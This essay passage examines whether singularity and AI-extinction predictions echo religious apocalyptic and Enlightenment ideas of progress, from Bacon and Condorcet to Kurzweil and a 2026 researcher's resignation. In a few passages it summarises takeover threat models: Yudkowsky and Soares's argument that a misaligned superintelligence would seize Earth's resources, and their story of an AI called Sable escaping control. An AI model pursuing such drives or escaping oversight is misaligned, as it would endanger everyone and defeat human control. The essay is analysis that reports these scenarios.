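Kurzweil was less convincing about the choice of data. He said that adding more computing devices only made the trend clearer, which is a fair reply about computers. Lanier had also objected to putting the Cambrian explosion and modern technology on a single curve, as if they were the same sort of thing, but Kurzweil responded by describing that curve again.

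He gave a divided answer on predestination. He wrote that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable, but that evolution would continue its exponential pace. That leaves people free to influence what happens along the way, though apparently not whether the acceleration continues. He also called the coming developments "neither utopian nor dystopian" and listed dangers as well as benefits. But he then gave strong support to critics who see eschatology in his work. He said that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, that people have described God as an infinite degree of these same qualities, and that evolution was therefore moving "in a spiritual direction".

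The two arguments barely depend on each other. Lanier's case about software would have been just as strong without the word "eschatology", and even if Kurzweil had completely won the dispute about software, his belief could still have resembled a religious one.

At the Singularity Summit in 2008, a journalist asked Kurzweil whether the singularity had become a religious movement within science. According to *Ray Kurzweil: The Singularity is Not a Religion* (2008), he replied that the idea "did not start from religion" but came from more than thirty years of research on technology trends. He conceded that some people were looking for a rapture, and that the singularity would achieve some things that religions had sought, such as a way to forestall death.

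In this reply, he denies that his view descends from religious belief but largely grants that it resembles it. His evidence about descent is his own account of how he reached his view, and he has a stake in the question. The account deserves some weight, because anyone can check his graphs and because Good's earlier argument doesn't rely on religious premises either. But it can't show why the idea attracted his audience, or why he read immortality into curves that measured the price of computing.

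### Cases that test the features

A list of apocalyptic features is useful only if some movements don't fit it. Marxist revolution has most of the features on Geraci's list. Marxists divide the world into exploiters and exploited, "alienation" is one of Marx's own terms, and a classless society is a new world. Marxists don't promise purified bodies, but Hughes notes that they expect human nature to become unselfish under socialism, which could loosely count as the same feature. The overlap is consistent with Cohn's view of medieval millenarians as forerunners of modern totalitarian movements. But if the features fit Marxism nearly as well as they fit Kurzweil, they describe radical hope for a new society in general, and uploading is what ties Kurzweil specifically to Paul and Revelation.

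Warnings of nuclear winter do not fit the apocalyptic pattern. In 1983 a group of scientists that included Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across much of the world. The calculation involves no cosmic struggle, new world or new bodies. It also fails Cohn's test, because his five marks all describe a salvation and the calculation predicts none. Climate forecasts fail for the same reasons. They are also conditional, because the expected warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, whereas Revelation and 4 Ezra do not contain a range of outcomes for different policies.

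Looser definitions do include such warnings. In an abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, the anthropologist Steve Rayner described prophecies of doom as combining a force beyond human beings, such as gods, ancestors or nature, with a moral demand to reform. He thought modern warnings keep these traits despite their claim to a scientific basis. Climate forecasts, at least as campaigners present them, fit that description well. A doctor's warning to a smoker would also fit if it concerned the whole human race. Such a broad description may help us understand how people talk about danger, but it can't help us tell a sound warning from a false one.

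The Y2K bug illustrates the difficulty. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the year as 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and some secular survivalists bought generators and guns. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment. Very little went wrong on the day. Hughes reports that many analysts credited the repairs, though people still dispute whether the spending was necessary. The apocalyptic features lay only in how some people interpreted the bug, which was the same technical fault that worried the engineers.

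In *Apocalypse without God* (2022), the political theorist Ben Jones proposes a stricter rule, which is to study only secular thinkers who explicitly refer to religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. He revives a complaint by Judith Shklar and Hans Blumenberg that "secular apocalyptic thought" is a vague concept and too often serves as a rhetorical weapon. Smart would qualify through his use of Teilhard. Kurzweil is a harder case because his most direct reference is a joke, a photograph in *The Singularity Is Near* of him holding a placard with the book's title, like a street prophet. Good's pun about a *deus ex machina* would not qualify him. The rule prevents critics from seeing influences that aren't there, but it would also exclude anyone who absorbed the pattern from the surrounding culture without noticing, which is what Geraci believes happened.

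## Human extinction and religious apocalypse

By Geraci's definition, a prediction that machines will simply kill everyone isn't apocalyptic, because no new world follows. Many critics still call such predictions apocalyptic. Thomas Moynihan, a British historian of ideas, thinks this confuses two nearly opposite beliefs. In his book *X-Risk* (2020), he argued that people could not conceive of human extinction until they stopped assuming that the universe shared their values.

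### Moynihan's distinction

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan argues that an apocalypse completes the meaning of history, while extinction "heralds only the ending of sense". In an apocalypse, God separates the good from the wicked, the faithful learn what their suffering was for, and the universe turns out to have been just all along. Extinction brings no divine judgment, no salvation for the chosen and no new world. The only creatures known to care about right and wrong disappear, and the planets continue without them.

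Moynihan (2020) supports the distinction with a history in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*. In ancient stories, he writes, the end of the world always carries a moral lesson or leads to a rebirth. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but thought that nature eventually makes up for every loss. In the seventeenth century people began to accept that whole planets could perish, but they generally assumed that many others were inhabited. Only in the 1770s did Baron d'Holbach write that if the Earth were destroyed, humanity would vanish with it for good. In the same decade the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting the Earth. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague destroys humanity while the rest of nature lives on.

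If this history is right, the fear of extinction has its own origins in the study of fossils, comets and probability. A critic can't trace it to the Book of Revelation merely because both involve the end of the human race.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has also written a history of the idea, agrees on the main point. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) writes that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible. Torres also criticizes the movement, describing the worldview of AI's ideologues as "just like Christianity". SSRC's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes this description skeptically. Torres's two views are consistent because the comparison with Christianity concerns the purpose and hope that people find in AI, which extinction does not offer.

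Religion News Service points out that the religious and AI warnings are both conditional. At least some people will escape if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values, which means giving it goals that people would endorse. In Hal Lindsey's prophecies, however, the tribulation comes whatever anyone does, and faith only determines who avoids it. Alignment is supposed to prevent the catastrophe altogether, sparing believers and sceptics alike. The biblical story of Jonah is a closer parallel. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the whole city repents, and God spares it. Even so, Nineveh's survival depends on God's judgment of its conduct, and AI alignment involves no such judge.

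### Yudkowsky and Soares as a test case

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes one of the bleakest predictions about AI, so it is a good test of the charge that such predictions repeat religious beliefs about the apocalypse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. They start from the fact that engineers don't write the goals of current systems by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and the system acquires whatever drives happen to produce that behaviour. Once the system has more options, those drives may lead it to do things its trainers never wanted. Similarly, evolution favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with slightly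 wrong goals would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy, no particular reason to leave people their share, and the ability to take it.

Every step of this is disputable, but none involves a moral order. The machine neither hates nor punishes anyone. The developers die along with the people who begged them to stop, and nobody survives to learn from it. The book therefore describes an extinction by Moynihan's test.

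It also lacks Lindsey's timetable. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome but not the date or the route, much as someone who drops an ice cube into hot water knows that it will melt but can't say where each molecule will go. Their story about an AI called Sable that escapes control is meant only to illustrate one way it might happen. In *The Problem*, a separate statement that the two men helped to write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are slightly more definite about timing. They say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They call extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. But unlike Lindsey, who offered no policies for preventing the tribulation, they say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares's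 book calls for an international ban.

Thelot nevertheless fits such warnings into a six-stage millenarian pattern: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention that saves it, and utopia. The warnings don't fit the end of the pattern well, and the end matters most. In Thelot's own summary of the doomers' scenario, the machine outwits and destroys everyone. The utopia comes from the predictions of AI optimists, or from what might follow if the danger passed.

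Another problem is that Thelot's examples include scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who found a real asteroid heading for Earth would fit much of the same pattern, but that would not be a reason to ignore the astronomer. Thelot nonetheless concludes from the similarities that warnings about AI should concern policymakers less and are more interesting as expressions of "repressed ancient anxieties".

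### Where redemption returns

Many of the people who warn of extinction also describe what humanity stands to gain if it gets AI right, which makes the religious comparison much stronger. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews a book by Adam Becker that opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, including perfect health, immortality, and a standard of living at least as good as mansions with robotic servants for everyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines so many future lives that, if one teardrop stood for all the joy in each life, the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for longer than the stars will shine. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, and ended with a chapter on what humanity might become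 across the galaxy if it survived.

Moynihan accepts that old religious expectations may still influence how people think about AI and the future. Some people concerned with AI risk seem to imagine that an aligned superintelligence would answer every question and end all disagreement, which reminds him of the Christian millennium. The hope of filling the universe with conscious life reminds him of an older belief that a perfect creation must be a full one. Theists believed the world was already full, but astronomers have found no sign of other minds, so the theists' successors have made fullness a goal. He now thinks he may have stretched his own ideas to fit such expectations at the end of *X-Risk*, where he wrote about intellect triumphing over nature. He does not think any of this means that the danger from AI is unreal.

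The case for caution about AI can be made without the promise of a heavenly future. Most of what Bostrom thinks is at stake would disappear without that promise, because nearly all the value he counts lies in future lives. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, argues from the number of people now alive. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, roughly a thousandth of the current population. Gowers had always worried more about climate change, and he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be about AI.

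By Moynihan's criterion, people who would welcome humanity's replacement come closest to true apocalyptic belief. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. On this view, the end of humanity would serve a purpose, and what mattered most would live on in better beings. Moynihan finds the same thought in Teilhard de Chardin, who wrote that the next stage of intelligence required "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

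Moynihan also sees today's quarrel between people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to restrain it as a repetition of a much older religious split. Christians long associated spiritual perfection with death, and they disagreed about whether to hurry towards it. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly, while the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to become divine by throwing off every moral restraint. The parallel is good for the accelerationists but weaker for their opponents, because Gregory believed in the perfection he was cautious about, whereas someone can oppose a dangerous machine without thinking it perfect in any sense.

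The anthropologist Beth Singler's article *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), part of the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, draws on online and in-person fieldwork among transhumanists and groups focused on superintelligence. She found that the prospect of a posthuman future inspired hope in some and despair in others. This helps to explain why Moynihan's distinction is easier to apply to a text than to a person, since the same person can feel pulled between expecting a meaningless extinction and expecting a nearly endless good life. But Singler's evidence is about what people feel, and people can despair over a forecast whether or not it is sound.

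### The Coxon resignation

These questions reached a wide public after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

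In his most widely repeated sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He was reporting that his colleagues considered this possible. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worried about what happens when others repeat such a warning as if it set a date for extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger's timeframe ends in 2036, about six years after Coxon's.

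The news site Zeteo (2026) collected posts by others who agreed. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan yet for the risks of AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought AI could go badly in several ways and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.

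Coxon was more measured in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* than his posts might suggest. He said that "the word doom is kind of silly", and that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. But he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

The American historian Nils Gilman responded within days in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026). He interprets the affair using the ideas of Eric Voegelin, a German-American political philosopher who thought that movements such as Marxism and fascism tried to bring the last judgement forward into ordinary history. Gilman argues that Silicon Valley does the same whether it promises abundance or extinction, because in both cases a small caste of initiates believes it is overseeing a process that will soon deliver the final verdict. He introduces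 the argument by recounting a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who mocks the idea that AI will either make people immortal or kill them all, with "nothing in between".

Gilman's description suits some company heads better than it suits Coxon. Hubinger and Coxon predicted no verdict, and Wolfe's several bad outcomes are what Kelly says is missing. Coxon was also attacking the initiates. In a post that the blogger paddo reproduces in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's people think nobody else will act responsibly and that "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". This is the belief in a unique historical mission that Hughes warned futurists about, and Coxon gave it as a reason for leaving. Gilman also misstates Hubinger's estimate as the odds of extinction "this decade", which makes extinction sound much more imminent than Hubinger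 forecast.

The essayist Rebecca Solnit also used religious language. The full title of *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) sets "the worshippers of machines" against human beings. Her evidence is mostly about the present. She reports that Amazon is backing a data centre in Texas whose gas plant would generate 7.65 gigawatts, and that a false report prepared with AI, about nuclear components on a Chinese ship, nearly started a war. She also cites climate campaigners who say nobody needs to wonder whether AI might destroy the world while its data centres are burning so much gas. These are good reasons to worry about more than extinction, but they don't make extinction less likely. Her title also accuses people of wanting to kill us, while Coxon accused them only of risking it.

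### Race, profit and the Antichrist

Other critics focus more on whom the warnings help than on what they say. Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University in Britain made the most sweeping criticism of this kind in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), another contribution to the symposium. Ali thinks Geraci missed something by considering religion without race, because European Christians developed the two together as they conquered and ruled other peoples. He connects the fear of losing control to machines with "White Crisis", an anxiety among white people that others are challenging their dominance. In his view, talk of existential risk is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving that dominance.

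Ali's history might explain why stories of machine revolt so often resemble stories of slave revolt. The word *robot* comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and in the 1920 play that introduced it, the robots rise up and destroy humanity. It is much harder to show that the same anxiety motivates a particular researcher. Centuries of entanglement are not evidence about Hubinger's reasons in particular, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training would be just as strong or weak if someone in Lagos or Jakarta had made it. Thelot's complaint about inequality is narrower and easier to check. The best-known visionaries are overwhelmingly Western men, and Thelot expects only people who can afford the technology to share in the promised salvation. The idea of an elect therefore reappears, but only in the good future, since extinction would kill the rich too.

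James O'Sullivan, writing in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, argued that prophecies about superintelligence serve the people who build it. After Coxon's resignation, the British science writer Philip Ball made a similar case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says the industry has imposed the story of extinction by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the danger then becomes further proof of their genius. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, the interviewer replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wants people to challenge the framing rather than the numbers.

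Ball is right that the interviewer should have asked where the figure came from, since it was a personal estimate. But a story that is useful to a company can also be true, so someone eventually has to examine the numbers.

The people accused have answered mainly by pointing to money they have given up or would give up. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he kept some financial stake in the industry. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his own equity for a 1% better chance of survival and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Such a statement is weak evidence of sincerity until someone acts on it, as Coxon did by leaving.

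The speakers' demands are better evidence of their motives. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the whole enterprise. Neither demand seems to serve the builders. O'Sullivan's accusation fits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, more closely. He said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but wrote in an essay published the day before that slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Even this doesn't settle his motives, because a person who sincerely expected a more reckless rival to take the lead would say the same thing.

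Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, made a religious argument against people who warn of catastrophe. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he discussed the Antichrist as someone who might really come to power. According to press reports based on recordings, Thiel expected the Antichrist to rise by talking constantly about Armageddon. People frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government that promised them "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He said the Antichrist of an earlier age would have been an evil scientist, but in this century it would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. Thiel had once been an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

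Secular critics call Yudkowsky apocalyptic to discredit him, whereas Thiel takes the apocalypse seriously and objects that Yudkowsky is on the wrong side of it. Thiel also has large investments in technology companies, so O'Sullivan's question about who benefits applies to him at least as well as to the people he was attacking.

His political worry does not depend on scripture. A ban on superintelligence would require governments to track advanced chips everywhere and act against any country that refused to comply, and officials could abuse these powers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such enforcement because they think everyone will die without a ban. Whether they are right to accept it depends on how likely that outcome is and how narrowly a treaty could define the powers.

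## Utopia and progress: the older ideas named as ancestors

The hope that machine intelligence will vastly improve life has different supposed ancestors from the fear that it will kill everyone. Critics and enthusiasts have both traced the ancestry of this hope, and they name many of the same people. Critics cite Francis Bacon or Teilhard de Chardin to argue that the singularity is old religion or old optimism, while enthusiasts cite them to argue that serious people have thought along these lines for centuries.

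### Utopia, progress and rupture

A utopia is a picture of an ideal society. Thomas More invented the word in 1516 for an imaginary island, punning on the Greek for "no place" and "good place". Writers often describe utopias mainly to show the faults of their own society, without expecting the utopias to arrive. People who believe in progress make a claim about history, that life has been getting better and will go on getting better, possibly without end. Millenarians, by contrast, expect a sudden break.

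These beliefs can mix, and historians have long suspected that faith in progress grew out of Christian hopes. Hughes (2010), in *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, accepts much of that history but clearly distinguishes Enlightenment thinkers, who expected continual improvement, from the dominant Christian story, in which little would change until Christ returned.

Kurzweil's statement that the singularity is "neither utopian nor dystopian" is accurate if "utopian" means a finished, ideal society. He describes no ideal laws or institutions, lists dangers, and expects intelligence to keep growing forever. But he also promises people control over their own mortality. Krüger (2021), in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, says Kurzweil offers a universal solution to humanity's problems. Krüger quotes Kurzweil's definition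 of the singularity but stops just before this disclaimer. Krüger should have included it, although Kurzweil is only denying that anything will be perfect, and everything could still get better without limit.

His view is therefore mainly a doctrine of progress, in which improvement becomes so fast that people experience it as a break. Vinge's strong event horizon, by contrast, is a real break. Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about a mechanism that could just as well leave people worse off, so it is neither a doctrine of progress nor a utopia.

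Establishing that an older writer is an ancestor of the singularity movement requires evidence that later people read him or absorbed his ideas from others. Citations by the singularity's proponents are the best evidence, but their dates matter. A writer who cites Bacon in 2005 may have gone looking for respectable predecessors long after making up his mind. Where there are no citations, a known intermediary can make it likely that an idea was passed on, but without either there is evidence only of similarity.

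### Bacon and Condorcet

Bacon's *New Atlantis*, which appeared soon after his death in 1626, is about sailors who land on an unknown island where a college of researchers pursues "the effecting of all things possible". Hughes begins his history of techno-millennial thought with this book and quotes its hopes for longer life, the partial restoration of youth and the making of new species, which are similar to the hopes of the Extropians.

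The Extropians claimed Bacon as an ancestor. According to Critical Posthumanism, Max More suggested a new calendar that would count its years from the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum* in 1620. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) also places Bacon near the start of the tradition. Proponents cite him for his method and ambition. The island in his *New Atlantis* has more in common with a modern AI laboratory than with the singularity. Its researchers decide among themselves which inventions to keep secret, sometimes even from the state, but it has no thinking machines or accelerating change, and its society has been stable for about nineteen hundred years.

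The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, comes much closer. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from the revolutionary government, and it appeared in 1795, the year after he died in prison. He divided history into ten stages, the last still to come. He wrote that the perfectibility of man is "truly indefinite", and that progress may vary in speed but will never go backwards, so long as the Earth keeps its place and no general cataclysm occurs. Kurzweil likewise says that his trends have continued through wars and depressions.

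Condorcet and Kurzweil even hedge about death in the same way. Condorcet said people would not become immortal but the average lifespan might have no fixed limit. Kurzweil says people will live as long as they want, which he calls subtly different from living forever.

Bostrom quotes Condorcet's passage on lifespan at length, and Hughes calls him "our proto-transhumanist Enlightenment hero". Both were writing after the movement had formed, so their citations show that transhumanists recognised themselves in Condorcet, not that Kurzweil got the idea from him. Condorcet's vision also differs greatly from the singularity in what drives progress. He relied on education, equality and the spread of science among ordinary people, not on a mind greater than the human one, and he expected morals to improve along with knowledge.

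Critics of Condorcet also anticipated some of the objections to Kurzweil. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus objected that a limit can exist even if we don't know where it is. He pointed out that breeders in Leicestershire were producing sheep with ever smaller heads and legs, but nobody thought the heads and legs would eventually vanish. Two centuries later, Lanier made the same argument against Kurzweil with his point about the dinosaurs.

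Krüger also finds the belief in acceleration in the eighteenth century. He quotes the historian Edward Gibbon on progress "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". Krüger treats this as a prediction, but Gibbon was describing the past, and he adds in the same sentence that ages of laborious ascent have been followed by a moment of rapid downfall. Krüger is more persuasive about why acceleration appealed to people. If progress speeds up, believers can hope to enjoy its benefits in their own lifetimes, and those who work for it can count on taking part.

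### Price and Priestley

Richard Price and Joseph Priestley, two English dissenting ministers, believed that God brought about progress through ordinary human effort. In 1768 Priestley predicted that people would gain ever more control over nature and live longer, happier lives, and that the end of the world would be "glorious and paradisaical, beyond what our imaginations can now conceive". That last phrase somewhat resembles the idea of the singularity as an event horizon, beyond which people cannot foresee the future.

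Price came even closer to the mechanism. In a 1784 pamphlet on the American Revolution, he wrote that one discovery may lead to so many more that it suddenly raises the whole species, like a spark that falls on a trail of gunpowder and sets off a mine. The image is much like Yudkowsky's chain reaction, but in Price's version human beings make all the discoveries and Providence guarantees the result.

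These men have two links to the singularity, but neither is strong evidence that the movement took over their idea of progress. The first is Unitarianism, which Priestley helped found in England and America and in which Kurzweil grew up. Krüger mentions Kurzweil's upbringing when discussing the hope that everyone will be saved, but warns against making too much of it, because other advocates of the singularity reached the same conclusion without a Unitarian upbringing.

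The other thread is mathematical. Price, a minister, edited and published the essay that contains Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Yudkowsky and his followers place this rule at the centre of good reasoning. The author of *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says in a comment there that Price valued the theorem partly because he thought it helped to prove God's existence. Yudkowsky is an atheist, and his circle uses the theorem without drawing that conclusion.

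### Hegel and Butler

In *Philosophy and the Singularity*, a collection of older texts, Steinhart, a philosopher sympathetic to the idea, calls Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) perhaps the first singularitarian philosophy. In Hegel's book, consciousness passes through a series of inadequate ways of understanding itself and the world until it reaches "absolute knowing". The historian Michael Bess, who is much less friendly to Kurzweil, also compares him to Hegel. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* says that Hegel, Teilhard and Kurzweil all treat the cosmos as an acorn growing into an oak, following a purpose it contained from the start.

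Hegel's ideas only resemble those of the singularity movement. Neither Steinhart nor Bess shows that any of its founders took the singularity from him, and the resemblance is limited. Hegel wrote that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age only when the age is ending. On that view, philosophy can't forecast a technology decades ahead.

Samuel Butler has a much better claim. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, he published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a local newspaper while farming sheep in New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expanded the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants are so alarmed by the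 argument that they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

In 1951 Turing said that machines would at some stage take control, in the way Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon*. So Butler's idea had reached one of the founders of computing decades before anyone called themselves a transhumanist. Good had worked under Turing and discussed thinking machines with him during the war.

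Butler, the ancestor best supported by early evidence, promised nobody a better world and took his argument from Darwin, not from Isaiah or Condorcet. This fits poorly with the view that the singularity is disguised faith in progress. In *Cosmos-politanism*, the political theorist Duncan Bell writes that Enlightenment thinkers had imagined improved human beings, but he too dates the important change to the period after Darwin, especially the early twentieth century, when biologists combined natural selection with genetics. Butler didn't have Good's whole argument, however. He thought people would keep improving machines, while in Good's argument the machines take over the designing.

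### Fedorov, Bernal and Teilhard

Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in Moscow who died in 1903, thought humanity's one common task was to use science to bring every dead ancestor back to life. He imagined gathering the scattered particles of their bodies and settling other planets to make room for them. Of the supposed forerunners of the singularity, he comes closest to the promise of resurrection in Moravec and Kurzweil. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope of recreating him.

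Evidence that Fedorov influenced either man is lacking. Most of his writing came out in Russian after his death, and an English selection appeared only in 1990, two years after Moravec's *Mind Children*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later adopted the Russian tradition's name in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Hughes wrote in 2012 that historians were only beginning to recover this strand of thought. Transhumanists seem mostly to have discovered Fedorov after arriving at similar hopes themselves.

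In 1929 the Irish physicist and Marxist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, in which he predicted that people "will not be content to manufacture life: they will want to improve on it". In *Transhumanism has never been modern*, the physicist Richard Jones quotes this prediction and treats Bernal's account of where it leads as Bernal's version of the singularity. Bernal imagined brains living in mechanical bodies, linked to one another in compound minds and spreading through space. Eventually consciousness might vanish as humanity dissolved into atoms that communicated by radiation, and perhaps into light. Bernal added that this might be an end or a beginning, "but from here it is out of sight". He also thought that people who stayed on Earth might end up in a human zoo without noticing, because it would be so well managed.

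The route from Bernal to the singularity is quite clear. The physicist Freeman Dyson admired Bernal's book and gave a lecture with the same title in 1972, and Vinge ended his 1993 lecture with a remark of Dyson's. Bostrom and Hughes both count Bernal as a forerunner. He is the most likely source of the singularity idea that critics find most religious, the escape from the body into something like pure mind. But he was an atheist and a communist, so anyone who wants to trace that hope to Christianity has to explain how it reached him.

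Teilhard's vision was openly religious. He thought human minds were joining into a single thinking layer around the Earth, the noosphere, which would converge on a final union with God at the Omega Point. In 1947 he wrote that electronic computers were speeding up thought and preparing a revolution in research. Steinhart calls him "the fore-runner of all contemporary theorists of the singularity".

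Teilhard influenced some singularity thinkers. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, and the cosmologist John Barrow equated the final state of a collapsing universe with Teilhard's Omega Point. Tipler later argued that this state would contain unlimited computation, enough to resurrect the dead. Krüger counts him among four main thinkers in the movement that wants artificial intelligences to succeed human beings. Bostrom acknowledges the same line of descent, but says that Tipler's ideas did not catch on among transhumanists and that present evidence of a universe that will expand forever has refuted him. Teilhard is an ancestor of Tipler and of John Smart, who cites him. He is at best a distant ancestor of Yudkowsky, and Good's argument does not depend on his ideas.

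### The family trees compared

The historian David Noble made the broadest claim of religious descent in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), where he argued that technology and religion had never really separated. He began in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena held that the practical arts could help humanity recover the likeness to God it had lost in the Fall. Noble traced this hope through medieval monks, Columbus, Bacon and the early members of the Royal Society to nuclear weapons, space flight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

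Noble's case is good for Bacon, who hoped that science would restore the power over nature that Adam had lost, and who put a prophecy from the Book of Daniel about the increase of knowledge on a title page in 1620. The case weakens as it approaches the present. Nearly everyone in medieval and early modern Europe was Christian, whatever their reasons for working, so the faith of inventors doesn't show that it motivated their inventions. In his chapter on artificial intelligence, Noble quotes researchers who longed for immortality, but people had that longing long before Eriugena.

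Krüger is more careful, separating transhumanists, who want to improve human beings, from those he calls technological posthumanists, who expect machines to replace them. He also finds sources outside theology, including the American myth of the frontier. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the US government's chief wartime science adviser, published *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which presented research as the continuation of the settlement of the West. Krüger sees the singularity as another frontier, which people cannot see across but machines may pass. This seems a plausible explanation of why the idea found an audience in California. But he overreaches when he writes that the singularity "proves to be a cultural rather than a technological idea", because an idea can be both, and his article explicitly leaves aside whether the technology is feasible.

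Enthusiasts cite older thinkers to give their ideas credibility. Steinhart hopes to make people aware of the "deep roots" of singularity thought, and his list includes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the historian Henry Adams, who drew history as a curve rising towards a vertical line. Bostrom is more selective, tracing transhumanism to the "rational humanism" of Newton, Locke, Kant and Condorcet and excluding both Nietzsche and Teilhard. These lists have the same weakness as Noble's. Plenty of people have thought that intelligence increases over time, and nearly all of them could be listed without having influenced anybody at the Singularity Institute.

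Hughes uses the history differently, because he is both a transhumanist and a critic of other transhumanists. He thinks Enlightenment writers turned religious hopes for a new body and a new society into projects for science. He traces these hopes from Bacon through religious and political movements, including the socialist clubs inspired by Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), in which a preacher declares that humanity has burst its chrysalis. But in his 2010 essay, Hughes warned other transhumanists against believing that progress is inevitable, and pointed out that some Enlightenment thinkers had doubted it. Denis Diderot, who imagined thinking machines and new species of humans, also wondered whether everything might be tending towards a large, inert sediment.

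Some transhumanists had already accepted this criticism. Max More, who had made "Perpetual Progress" the first of his Extropian principles, said in 2002 that a rapid move to a posthuman world was highly likely but not inevitable, and that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of all arguments for inevitability. In 2009 the board of Humanity+, the renamed World Transhumanist Association, rewrote the movement's 1998 declaration at Bostrom's urging. The original had warned against "ill-motivated technophobia"; the board now wrote that "not all change is progress" and that humanity faced serious risks.

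The language of inevitability is now more common among company heads. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Altman wrote that, after thousands of years of discovery, people had worked out how to "melt sand", turn it into computer chips and end up with artificial intelligence. The paper argues that this makes choices by particular firms and investors look like the natural course of history. Altman did leave out many of the decisions involved, but he also wrote that "human will" would pave the way, along with computing power and energy, which would be an odd thing to say if he thought the outcome was inevitable. His essay reads more like a request for investment, which is more persuasive if success looks certain, than a theory of history.

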